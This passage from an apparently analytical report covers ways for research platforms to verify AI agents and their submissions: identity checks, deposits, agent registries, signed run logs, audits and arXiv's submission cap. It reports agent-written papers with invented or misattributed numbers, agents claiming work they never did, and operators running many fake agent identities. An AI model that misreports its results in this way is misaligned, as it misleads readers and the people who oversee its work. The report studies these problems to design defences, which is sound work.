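In March 2025 STM followed up with a draft framework, announced in *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*. It recommends matching the check to the risk, so a guest editor, who can accept many papers, would have to prove more than a co-author. Northover's slides on the framework, *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, compare methods by whether they establish who someone is, give evidence that the person has done research, and provide a way to hold them accountable. A generic email address does none of these. A passport check is strong on identity and accountability but gives no evidence of research.

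Publishers have been slow to act on this. Lloyd (2026), a member of the STM group whose company sells identity services, writes that relatively little has changed and that most editorial systems still accept a personal email address. Lloyd argues that even small costs would help, because paper mills depend on creating identities cheaply and in bulk. This argument is convincing for a mill that needs thousands of accounts, but much less so for an operator who needs six.

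### Deposits

A platform could instead ask each operator for a deposit and keep it if the operator commits fraud. Suppose the deposit is $50 per identity, and the platform catches 60% of cheats but wrongly penalises 2% of honest users. On average, a cheat with six identities would deposit $300 and lose $180 of it, while an honest newcomer would deposit $50 and lose $1.

In general, if a cheat stands to gain *G* from a fraud that needs *n* identities, and the platform catches each identity with probability *p*, the deposit *D* deters the fraud only if

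*D* > *G* / (*np*).

If a fraud were worth $300, the price Ibrahim and colleagues paid for citations, and needed six identities, the deposit would have to be more than $83. It would have to be higher still if the cheat could use the same identities for several jobs before anyone noticed. The Agentic Journal of Political Science's $1 fee would add almost no deterrence, even if the journal charged it.

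Even a small charge also helps a platform group accounts, because those that pay from the same card or wallet probably share an operator. But $83 is trivial for some researchers and a serious obstacle for others, and some don't have a card that works abroad. A sponsor, such as a library or a scientific society, could cover the deposit for people it knows.

The table compares the checks roughly, on the assumption that the platform uses only one of them.

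| Check | Six identities for a cheat | One identity for an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A few minutes | A minute |
| ORCID record | Under an hour | A few minutes |
| ORCID with trust markers | Help from a dishonest organisation | Easy with an employer or publications, hard without |
| University login | Six stolen, borrowed or corruptly issued accounts | Seconds for staff and students, impossible for others |
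| Endorsement | Six successful requests, or one dishonest endorser | One request, which may fail without contacts |
| $50 deposit | $300 tied up | $50 tied up |
| Passport check | Six willing people or good forgeries | A fee and some loss of privacy |

### Credentials that name an operator

These checks all apply to people, so the platform also needs a record of which person runs which agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this identity binding and divides it into two steps, authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes doing this with signed credentials that also state what the agent may do.

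*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential, signed by the owner, that names one agent, lists its permissions and sets a start and end date. For example, a platform could use it to accept replication reports from the agent for three months but refuse reviews. The owner can revoke the credential early if the agent misbehaves. A platform would still need its own way to block the agent, since a dishonest owner has no reason to revoke the credential.

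A more basic gap is that a platform using the design alone can't tell whether an owner is real. The owner signs with a decentralised identifier, and the design's example uses a type that anyone can generate from a new cryptographic key. An operator could therefore invent 20 owners as easily as 20 agents, all with valid credentials. To prevent this, the identifier has to be vouched for by someone who has checked the owner, such as a university or an identity service.

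*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a similar principle, "traceable identity", which means it should be possible to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. Agents shouldn't be able to pass their credentials on, and deployers should renew them when the underlying model changes.

### Agent registries

Other projects try to identify agents through public registries. The best known is ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in *ERC-8004*. It has separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. According to OB-David in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, the software has run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. But the standard was still marked as a draft in April, and in October *AgentValve* still described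 it as proposed.

The identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire the agent's reputation with it. According to Ethereum's security notes on the proposal, Sybil attacks also remain possible, and the defence is left to outside reputation services. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of ERC-8004 on three blockchains, found widespread signs of such attacks. One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A fake rating cost $0.0027 on the cheapest chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. *AgentValve* reports that filtering out suspect reviewers leaves between 16% and 87% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the chain.

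*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends replacing the average rating with a median or a trimmed mean. This would stop one extreme rating from distorting the result, but in the 20-agent example the median is 9, even worse than the average. The paper's proposal to group reviewers by who funded their accounts and cap each group's contribution would help much more. The registry for independent checks comes closest to what science needs, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because hardly anyone had used it yet.

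The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) describes a registry that uses no blockchain or scores. Each agent has a log to which it can only add events, and each event contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old event would break the chain. The registry signs a summary of the log every five minutes, and independent witnesses sign it too. An agent that invented a long history would be easy to catch, because the log would show that it registered the events only recently. The registry must also state who holds each key, for example the agent's own software or the platform that hosts it.

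All this establishes that an agent is the same one as before, but one operator could still run 20 agents and keep a perfect log for each. The project is also at an early stage. It is an individual's draft, posted through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it has no formal standing there and expires in February 2027. The project's own registry serves more than 600 agents, but by August 2026 nobody else had built a working version from the document. Two outside reviewers had also found that the project's checking software sometimes verified a signature with a key supplied in the same file, so the check did not independently confirm who had signed it.

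### People whom the checks shut out

Identity checks fall hardest on honest people without connections. *Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher posted on Zenodo, describes asking arXiv for an exception to the endorsement rule because of a disability. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but endorsements can be hard to get. At least one astronomer tells strangers not to ask for one because there are too many requests to sort through. University logins also exclude people. STM notes that they are widespread in Europe and the US, but that institutions elsewhere often lack the technology and many researchers have no institutional email address.

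Lloyd's answer is to offer several routes to verification, so that someone without a university can use publications or an identity document instead. This seems right, but a cheat will take the easiest route, so the system is only as secure as that route. A platform can reduce the risk by letting newcomers in on a weaker check while giving their votes and ratings less weight at first. The open letter proposes a similar arrangement for arXiv, in which staff would review provisional submissions. That would take staff time, but only for people who can't get in any other way.

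### Borrowed names and hidden ones

Stricter checks will also create a market for real identities. Two-step login protects against a stolen password, but STM concedes that there is no straightforward defence when the owner willingly lets someone else use the account. A corrupt university administrator could also create new accounts on request. Checks still make it harder to obtain several identities, since an operator who wants six needs six real people to take part. Those people also take a risk if a platform treats all entries under one identity as the work of one operator, because a false report would count against their own papers.

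The opposite worry is that honest critics will lose their anonymity. A doctoral student who finds an error in a powerful professor's paper may not report it under their own name, and SocArXiv doesn't allow pseudonyms. But a platform can know that accounts belong to different people without knowing who those people are. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* stresses that linking an agent to an identity doesn't mean making the identity public. University login systems can already confirm that someone belongs to the institution without revealing their name, and can keep a record in case of misuse.

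A verified pseudonym would build on this. The student signs in through the university, which sends the platform a code instead of a name. The code is the same each time, so a second account, or a tenth agent, would appear under the same pseudonym and share one vote. If the platform finds evidence of fraud, it can ask the university to check its log. Other platforms would receive different codes, so nobody could track the student across platforms by comparing codes.

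Someone with positions at two universities could get two pseudonyms, but that is a fairly minor flaw. A more serious one is that the university can unmask the student, who may be criticising one of its professors. The student would then need a code from another source, such as a scientific society or a commercial identity service, and the platform would have to accept it on the same terms.

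## What can an attestation prove, and how should it be checked?

A platform that knows who runs an agent must still decide whether to believe what the agent files. Suppose an agent attests that "this code gave 84.0%", meaning a program answered 84.0% of a test set correctly. The agent could support this claim with any of five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
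|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Nothing, though the operator is now on record | The agent may have invented the number |
| Pasted log | Slips in copying from the log to the report | The agent may have invented or edited the log |
| Log signed by the operator | Unnoticed changes after signing | The log may have been false when the operator signed it |
| Record of the run, signed by an outside service | Most ways of inventing a result without running anything | The program may only print "84.0", or the run may be the best of many |
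| Rerun by another party | Code that doesn't give 84.0% on someone else's computer | The code may be faulty, or may not do what the paper describes |

An operator can get past even the fourth kind by choosing the best run. Suppose a method averages 82.1%, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of 20 runs will average about 84.0%, so the operator can get a genuine signed record of 84.0% for a method that usually does worse. A rerun with a new random seed would probably score closer to 82%, but one that reused the original seed could give 84.0% again.

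None of the five shows that the number means what the report claims. If the training data also included the test questions, the code might produce 84.0% every time without any tampering, but the score would still be little evidence of how the program handles new questions.

Reruns also need a rule for what counts as a match. On a 500-question test, 84.0% is 420 correct answers, and three fewer would give 83.4%. The platform should set the tolerance before anyone sees the rerun's result.

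### Signatures and append-only logs

A digital signature depends on a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. Signing a log and checking it takes three steps:

1. The signer's software computes the log's hash and uses a private key to turn it into a signature.
2. The signer publishes the log, the signature and the matching public key.
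3. A reader's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

If someone changes 84.0 to 86.0 after signing, the third step fails. But if the code gave 79.0% and the operator typed 84.0 before signing, every step succeeds. The signature shows which key signed the text and that the text hasn't changed since, but not whether the text is true.

In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a design for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) compare registering a signed statement to having it notarized. They warn that a signature may still verify after the signed information has turned out to be unreliable. They want people who make statements to be accountable for them and unable to hide them later. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*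 page lists the design as a proposed internet standard from June 2026.

A signature alone doesn't stop an operator from quietly replacing one signed report with another. An append-only log makes the replacement detectable. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes such logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. Software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. That final hash changes if anyone alters any entry.

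A short list of hashes is then enough to prove that a particular entry is in the log. The list contains only the hashes along the path from that entry to the final hash, or about 20 for a log with a million entries. A similar list can prove that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so nobody has removed or rewritten an old entry.

A log can still contain false entries, but the people they affect can find them. Website owners can watch certificate logs for certificates they never requested, and researchers could watch a similar log for replication reports on their papers. A dishonest log operator might show different versions to different people, so readers have to trust the operator or compare copies. Certificate logs accept only submissions that trace back to a recognised authority, because junk could otherwise make the logs useless. An open log for agents would need a similar condition.

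### Recording a run as it happens

An operator who signs their own log controls it from start to finish. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that somebody else should hold the key. Their tool, K-Veritas, works like this:

1. The operator types "kveritas run" in front of the usual command.
2. K-Veritas records what the code prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor, memory and graphics card use every second.
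3. It computes one hash of the whole record and sends only that hash to a server.
4. The server signs the hash with a key that the operator never holds.
5. K-Veritas produces a report that anyone can check in a browser.

The operator doesn't have to share the data, which makes the tool usable for medical or commercial research.

K-Veritas stops several easy kinds of fraud. If an operator edits a number in the paper, the number no longer matches the signed record, and editing the record breaks the signature. The tool also reports each run to the server when it ends, including failed runs, so the operator can't publish the best of 20 runs and hide the other 19 if K-Veritas observed them.

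Keita and Homan acknowledge that operators can still cheat. An operator can make the other 19 runs without K-Veritas, or write a program that keeps the graphics card busy and then prints a chosen number. Someone who controls the operating system can feed the tool false measurements, and someone who steals the server's key can sign anything. Their main argument is that K-Veritas would make fabricating a result take more effort, because it would require real computation or a compromised system instead of only a text editor.

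That may overstate the effort. The server receives only a hash, so it can't check the record itself. If an operator managed to send the hash of an invented record from an altered copy of the program, the server would sign it, even if the operator hadn't modified the operating system.

Readers also have to look at what a record contains. The public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan described it. One covers a small language model that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes, with the graphics card reaching 99% of capacity. Another covers a 1.8-second run with no measurable use of the processor or graphics card. Both have valid signatures. The short run was only an evaluation, and its report includes a note that there was too little activity to judge, but a reader who checked only the signature would miss this.

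K-Veritas can also record an agent's whole session. It logs each action of the chosen types before the action takes effect, so the agent can't leave one out. This would help with agents that claim to have finished work they never did.

Special hardware could close part of the remaining gap. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2026) proposes that authors run their code in a protected part of a processor, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what ran. But *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that defeats the latest versions of this protection from all three chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the operating system and physical access to the machine, to insert a small device between a memory chip and its slot. This is a good reason to follow Li's advice and use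 a cloud provider's computers instead of the operator's own. Even perfect hardware, as Li acknowledges, can't show whether the code follows the method in the paper.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A genuine record of a run doesn't help much if the paper reports the wrong number from it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the usual problem in papers from *Into the Unknown*, the test in which agents worked on open research problems. It compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' files. Of these, 158 were results with a proper source, 53 were results without one, and 45 were settings or extraction errors.

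Only six of the 53 unsupported numbers were missing from the files. The other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated the share of misattributed values at 81%. One paper reported the baseline's score, 0.9992, as the score of its new method. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the matching value in the files was the time a step took, in seconds.

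The obvious automatic check is to search the files for each number. This check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them did appear in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the context. It takes the set of words around a number in the paper, *C*, and the set of words in the label and file name of a matching value, *E*. The score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|),

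where the top is the number of shared words and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words in both sets together. If the paper's context has nine words, the label has four, and they share three, the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or about 0.32. The checker requires at least 0.12.

It then makes ten decoys by slightly changing the number, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749. It certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. This guards against certifying an invented number that happens to match something in a large file.

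The checker is usually right when it certifies a number. Of the 85 it certified, 78 had the right source, a precision of 92%. Its recall was much lower. In papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, it certified only 34% of the properly supported numbers.

A number that the checker doesn't certify may therefore still be properly sourced. In the final test, the checker certified about 23% of the results, and 57% of the rest had a proper source. At those rates, a paper with 100 results would have 77 uncertified, about 44 of them properly sourced. A platform that treated all 77 as false would be wrong about most of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that failure to verify a number is not evidence that it is false, and they recommend sending such numbers to a person.

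A language model can help identify which numbers are supported. Given the same evidence as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those had the right source. A platform could accept numbers that pass both checks and have people review the rest, starting with those that matter most to the conclusion.

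These rates come from one benchmark with unusually complete files, and both labellers belonged to the research team. The checker would also certify a number from a badly designed experiment or a results file the agent had made up. The checker would be more useful on files from a recorded run.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Misattribution is easier to prevent than to detect. If software inserts numbers directly from the result files, the agent has less chance to copy the wrong one. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps a list of every value its experiments produced, fills the tables from that list, and rejects a draft if the abstract or results contain a number that isn't on it. The writing agent can read the list but can't change it.

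When the researchers removed these checks, the number of papers that scored well enough for acceptance rose from three in ten to five in ten. Three of those five contained values that didn't appear in any measurement record. The rise could be chance, since there were only ten topics, but the scoring failed to keep out invented numbers. A platform that relied on similar scores would give operators a reason to switch verification off.

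The checks can still pass a meaningless experiment. One paper by the full system compared eight ways of testing a model, and all eight showed a bias of exactly zero because the experiment had gone wrong. The paper passed because the zeros were real outputs.

Other proposals cover more than numbers. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for four kinds of claims. A citation needs a real source with matching content, a number needs a recorded output, a description of the method needs matching code, and a conclusion has to follow from the other claims. Meng and colleagues audited 75 agent-written papers from five systems, partly by rerunning the code. For the worst system, the audit confirmed the reported score in only 42% of papers. Their own system passed this check 12 times out of 12, but they designed both the system and the audit.

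*From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds an automated test to an existing format that lists each claim with its conditions and what would disprove it. For the 84.0% claim, the test might specify the results file, the test set and the allowed difference. Someone still has to check that the test fits the claim, because an agent could write one that is too easy to pass.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a way to find claims that contradict their evidence without reading an agent's whole history. If an agent claimed a gain of 4.2 points but the log showed a smaller one, a reviewer could search for such contradictions and trace this one back to the draft. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) also propose measuring how much effort such an audit takes. This matters to platforms because a complete set of links between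 claims and evidence is of little use if nobody has time to follow them.

There is some evidence that keeping claims linked to their evidence makes papers easier to check, but less that it makes them more accurate. In an audit described in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), 3.6% to 16.7% of the claims from a system called XCIENTIST either didn't match their evidence or couldn't be verified. Three other systems did worse, mostly because they had more unverifiable claims.

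### Proofs and laboratory samples

Checking works best in mathematics. An agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the rules. Finding the proof may take days, but checking it usually takes much less time. Anyone can run the check, so readers don't have to trust the agent, its operator or an outside service.

A proof checker fully verifies only the formal statement. Suppose an agent tries to prove that a method works for every input that meets two conditions, but accidentally writes conditions that no input can meet at once. The checker will correctly accept the theorem, which is true only because it applies to no inputs. A reader still has to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what the paper claims, and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. These checks are usually far less work than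 reading the proof.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* suggests linking a claim about a new material to the sample, its diffraction pattern (a measurement of its structure), a database entry, and the threshold for calling it new. A signature from the instrument could show that nobody had changed the pattern since the measurement, but not that the right powder was in the holder. To check that, another laboratory would have to measure part of the same sample or make the material again, which can take weeks. Platforms should therefore describe signed laboratory data as unaltered, not as verified.

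### Random audits

A platform that can't afford to check every entry thoroughly can check some at random. If it checks a share *s* of entries, the chance of missing any one false entry is 1 − *s*. The chance of catching at least one of *k* false entries is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If 5% of entries are checked at random, an operator who files 40 false ones has about an 87% chance of being caught at least once, but one who files five has only a 23% chance. Raising that 23% to 90% would mean checking about 37% of all entries. Random audits therefore work well against operators who file many false entries but poorly against those who file only a few.

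These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false entry examined. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the chances fall to about 80% for 40 false entries and 18% for five.

An operator can also spread 40 false entries over eight accounts, five in each. The platform is still 87% likely to catch at least one entry, but on average it would catch fewer than two of the eight accounts. If the platform knows that one operator runs all eight accounts, it can respond to one confirmed fraud by checking everything that operator has filed.

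The platform should draw the sample only after the entries are in, or operators would know which ones to prepare carefully. It can also check newcomers more often. If 1,000 of 10,000 entries come from new operators, the platform could check 20% of those and about 3.3% of the rest, which is still 500 audits. A new operator with five false entries would then have a 67% chance of being caught. An established operator would face less risk, so a patient cheat could build up a good record before submitting false entries.

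### Who pays for the checks?

Li tested protected hardware on papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that computing cost an average of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper, depending on the cloud provider. The journal introduced a $79 submission fee in August 2025 to fund its own checks, and Li calculates that it could save more than 99%.

This comparison favors the hardware unfairly, because the $79 also pays for people's work, while Li's figure covers only computing, with authors doing the work themselves. In one batch of 34 runs, nine failed, typically because of missing software or restricted data, and somebody has to sort out such problems.

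At $1.57 each, 500 audits would cost $785 in computing, or about 8 cents per entry when spread over 10,000 entries. At $365 each, the average cost of reproducing a study at top economics journals, they would cost $182,500, or about $18 per entry. The real cost is probably somewhere in between, because agents can do many of the reruns but a person should look at the failures.

How a platform pays for audits also affects how honest they are. An auditor hired by the operator has a reason to pass the entry, and one who keeps the fines from failed audits has a reason to find fault. It would be better to pay auditors a fixed amount from a common fund and let the platform assign them. The money could come from a small fee on every entry, with waivers like those *Management Science* offers to authors who can't pay. It could also come from research funders and libraries, which benefit from a reliable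 record.

Operators should still prepare the work for auditing. Li argues that authors know their own code and data best, and an agent can package its files and run log with little extra effort. The platform could automatically test whether the package runs and return it for repair if it doesn't, so auditors spend their time checking the result instead of looking for missing files.

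## What rate limits would work, and whom would they hurt?

Random audits protect readers only while the number of audits keeps pace with the number of entries. A platform that can audit 500 entries a month covers 5% of 10,000 entries but only 2.5% of 20,000. A rate limit is one way to keep audits in proportion to entries, and arXiv is now trying one on a very large scale.

### How arXiv came to set a cap

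arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so growth rose from about 10% a year to about 40%. According to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, monthly submissions have grown more since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when there were 17,271, than in all the years before.

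The number of moderators has grown more slowly than submissions. Scientific American's *ArXiv.org Reaches a Milestone and a Reckoning*, from about 2022, reported roughly 200 moderators, and Cutts puts the number at about 300. That makes about 86 submissions per moderator in November 2022 and 135 in September 2026.

Moderators' load is uneven, so the average of 135 a month can hide overload in some categories. That average is less than five a day, and some moderators were already handling up to 30 a day in the earlier period. But submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and a moderator who knows particle physics can't easily help there. Data & Society's *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* explains that moderators often rely on a single quick look, which works because they know the authors, the subfield and its long-running arguments.

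arXiv first restricted the kinds of paper that are easiest to generate. In October 2025 it began turning away review articles and position papers in computer science unless the author could prove that a journal or conference had accepted them. arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules, 404 Media reported. Many of the reviews were little more than an annotated bibliography, according to The Decoder. The rule saves moderators work by handing it to journals and conferences, so it does nothing for the total amount of checking that science needs. It also delays an honest author who wants to publish an opinion while a debate is still going on.

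Other servers temporarily stopped taking some or all submissions. The Center for Open Science paused submissions to its general server, OSF Preprints, in August 2025. In November, SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators and write a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). A pause on a topic is easy to enforce, but it blocks careful papers on AI along with careless ones.

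arXiv tightened its endorsement rules in January 2026 and introduced a one-year ban for careless AI use in May, but the pressure on it continued. In July, CERN Courier reported that rejection rates were up and that the number of papers held for closer review was rising even faster.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two new papers to arXiv per calendar month and have up to three active at once. Moderators could already limit prolific submitters at their discretion. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit unclear. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out new norms and improves its tools.

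According to the announcement, September's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers.

arXiv designed the details around moderators' time:

- Rejected papers count, because somebody had to look at them.
- A paper that the author deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count.
- A paper that moderators hold into the next month doesn't use up a place in that month.
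- Only the person who submits a paper uses up a place, and the co-authors don't.

An older arXiv rule has the same purpose. *Third party submission* limits proxies, who upload papers for other people, to 10 papers a day unless they have prior approval. Under the same rule, arXiv may delete excessive batches from the queue all at once.

Another reason, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, is that a fairly small share of authors submit many weak papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks (statement quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv also complains about thin papers and "salami" papers that split one study into several articles.

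Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, argues that this reason counts against the cap, because if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should act against them instead of limiting everyone. Avasthi also objects that arXiv has set no criteria for lifting the cap, and that it now ties the pace of published science to the number of volunteers. Cutts is more sympathetic to the cap, arguing that more papers do not necessarily mean more progress.

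Avasthi is right that a uniform cap is crude, but moderators would have to find the worst authors before they could target them, and arXiv is short of moderators' time. A fixed number is also harder to dispute than a moderator's judgement that somebody's work is too thin. The lack of criteria for ending the limits is a more serious flaw, because without them temporary limits easily become permanent.

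### What happened in the first month

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. But October is a day longer, and the number per day rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Over the previous two years, the average rise was nearly 3% a month. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month of data isn't enough to separate its effect from normal variation over the academic year.

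The cap limits how many papers each person can submit, so it does nothing about growth in the number of people who submit one or two. If a few authors had been submitting a large share of all papers, the total should still have fallen. Perhaps these authors create much of the moderators' work but submit a small share of the papers, or their co-authors now submit for them. Support tickets and waiting times would be a better test than the number of papers, because the cap was meant to save moderators' time.

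### What a limit can attach to

A platform for agents has to decide whose entries to count together, and each choice protects something different.

| Limit per | What it mainly protects | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The server | File steadily below the limit |
| Account | The people who check entries, if accounts are hard to get | Open more accounts |
| Operator | The people who check entries | Borrow or buy identities |
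| Institution | The people who check entries | Use several institutions, or none |
| Target paper | The authors of that paper | Spread entries over many papers |

A limit per institution would give universities a reason to supervise their researchers. It might have helped with the AI-written commentaries in *Neurosurgical Review*, 87 of which came from one university. But the limit would have to grow with the size of the institution, and one careless researcher could use up their colleagues' share of the quota.

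A limit on reports per target paper would stop 50 agents from attacking one author with 50 critical reports in a week. It wouldn't have stopped the Statcheck comments, since each paper got only one. Researchers could also protect their own weak paper by arranging for friendly reports to use up the limit, so the platform would have to reserve some of the reports for operators it chooses at random.

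Whatever the limit attaches to, human checking should set the number, not server capacity. If people can check *K* entries a month, *N* operators are active, and each uses a share *u* of the quota on average, the quota *q* should satisfy

*qNu* ≤ *K*.

Suppose ten moderators each give 20 hours a month and spend ten minutes on each entry. Together they can check 1,200 entries a month. If the platform has 1,000 active operators who use 30% of their quota on average, it can allow each operator four entries a month.

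Agent4Science's limit of one paper an hour lets one agent post 744 papers in a 31-day month. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 124 hours, more than half the time those ten moderators can give. The limit may be fine on a social network where nobody has to check the posts, but not where readers will treat the entries as part of the scientific record.

### What 496 accounts would cost

Someone uploaded 991 false records to Zenodo in March 2026. Under a limit of two uploads per account each month, a person with one account would need about 41 years to upload that many, but a person who could open 496 accounts could still finish within a month.

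The value of the cap therefore depends on how hard it is to get an extra identity. If an account takes a minute to open, 496 of them take about eight hours, and a script could do most of that. If each one required a $50 deposit, the same flood would require $24,800 in deposits. At Agent4Science's limit, two agents would be enough, so even strict identity checks would hardly slow the flood.

Free accounts also make the cap worse for honest users. In the example with ten moderators, 496 fake accounts, each using its full quota of four, would file 1,984 entries, more than the moderators could check even if honest operators filed nothing. If the platform responded by lowering the quota, honest users could file fewer entries, while the forger could open more accounts.

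In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each principal investigator to six grant applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Inventing a second investigator to get around the limit is very difficult, because investigators normally apply through an institution that employs them and answers for the money. Evading it would mostly mean persuading a real colleague to lead the application, which is possible but hard to do hundreds of times.

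### When does flooding stop paying?

A flood is worthwhile if each false entry brings in more, on average, than it costs. Let *g* be the gain from an entry that survives, and *p* the chance that the platform catches it before it brings any gain. The writer pays *c* to produce the entry and *f* as a fee, and loses a deposit *D* if the platform catches it. An identity costs *I* to obtain and can file *m* entries before the platform blocks it. Flooding stops paying when

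(1 − *p*)*g* < *c* + *f* + *I*/*m* + *pD*.

The gain from an entry, multiplied by the entry's chance of surviving, must be less than the sum of three costs: the cost of producing and filing the entry, the entry's share of the cost of an identity, and the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it.

The rate limit works by reducing *m*, the number of entries one identity can file. Suppose an identity costs $50 and lasts three months before the platform blocks it. A limit of two entries a month allows six in total, so the identity adds $8.33 to the cost of each. A limit of one an hour allows about 2,160, so it adds about two cents. If identities are free, *I*/*m* is zero and even a strict limit adds nothing.

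Ibrahim and colleagues bought citations at $60 for each paper that carried them, which gives a rough value for *g*. Suppose an agent can write such a paper for $1, identities are free and there is no fee. If the platform catches 20% of false papers, the expected gain before the writing cost is $48, and the deposit has to be more than $235 to make false papers unprofitable. If the platform catches 60%, that gain falls to $24, and a deposit of about $38 is enough. Better checking therefore reduces the deposit honest users have to put down, so a platform with little money should probably spend it on detection before raising its charges.

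The condition also implies that deposits fail when a single false paper is valuable enough to the person submitting it. A researcher who needs one more publication to get a job might value it at $5,000. Even if the platform catches 60% of false papers, the deposit would have to exceed $3,300 to deter this person, and few honest students could pay that. Deposits can discourage people from submitting low-value entries in bulk, but deterring a single valuable fraud requires something else, such as the loss of the person's reputation.

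### Fees

Splitting the work among many accounts can get around a per-account cap, but it doesn't reduce the total paid when every entry carries a fee. At $100 each, the 991 Zenodo records would have cost $99,100 whether they came from one account or 496.

IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a charge of this kind for 2026. It charged $100 per paper, waived the fee if none of the paper's authors was on another submission, and put the money towards supporting reviewers. The exemption is fair to students and small groups with only one paper, but on an open platform it would also bring back the problem of false identities, since a forger could put a different invented author on each paper and never pay. A conference has some protection against this because it expects an author to come and present the work.

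A fee also charges honest authors for every paper, including those that cause no trouble. At $100 a paper, a lab that files 30 sound replication reports a year would pay $3,000. This would discourage replication, which earns researchers little credit, so a platform that wants replications might charge authors only for original papers and have a funder cover the fees for replications.

### Deposits for each entry

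A refundable deposit is easier on honest users. If the deposit is $40 and there is a 2% chance of losing it by mistake, an honest entry costs 80 cents on average. The larger burden is that someone who files two entries a month would have $480 tied up if the platform keeps each deposit for six months so readers have time to find problems.

The rules for forfeiting a deposit matter as much as its size. Operators should lose the money only for fraud or negligence, because if they could lose it over an honest error, they would avoid difficult work and hide their mistakes. Forfeited deposits, like fines from audits, should go to someone who has no say in the verdict.

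### Quotas that grow

A platform can start every operator on a small quota and raise it as their entries pass checks. This helps honest operators who submit a lot and soon need a larger quota. It also makes a new false identity less useful than an established honest one.

But the quota can grow only as fast as someone audits the work. If a platform audits 5% of entries at random, an operator who files two a month gets an audit about once every ten months. At the 20% rate suggested earlier for newcomers, that becomes once every two and a half months. If each additional monthly entry required three successful audits, even a newcomer audited at 20% would wait seven or eight months for the first increase. Operators should therefore be able to request and pay for an extra audit, provided the platform chooses the auditor.

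An operator could build up a good record and then abuse it. The platform can limit the damage by capping quotas, counting reruns and original papers separately, and cutting an operator's quota sharply after one confirmed fraud.

JPART, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, has a simple version based on failures instead of successes. In 2026 an author may submit up to four manuscripts, but no more once the editor has rejected three without sending them to reviewers. Each number includes one extra for the first year, so the normal limits appear to be three and two. An author whose papers are sent to reviewers can therefore submit more papers than an author whose papers aren't. The journal plans to assess the one-year pilot's effects on reviewers and authors in June 2027, which should provide better evidence than arXiv's monthly totals.

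### Computational postage

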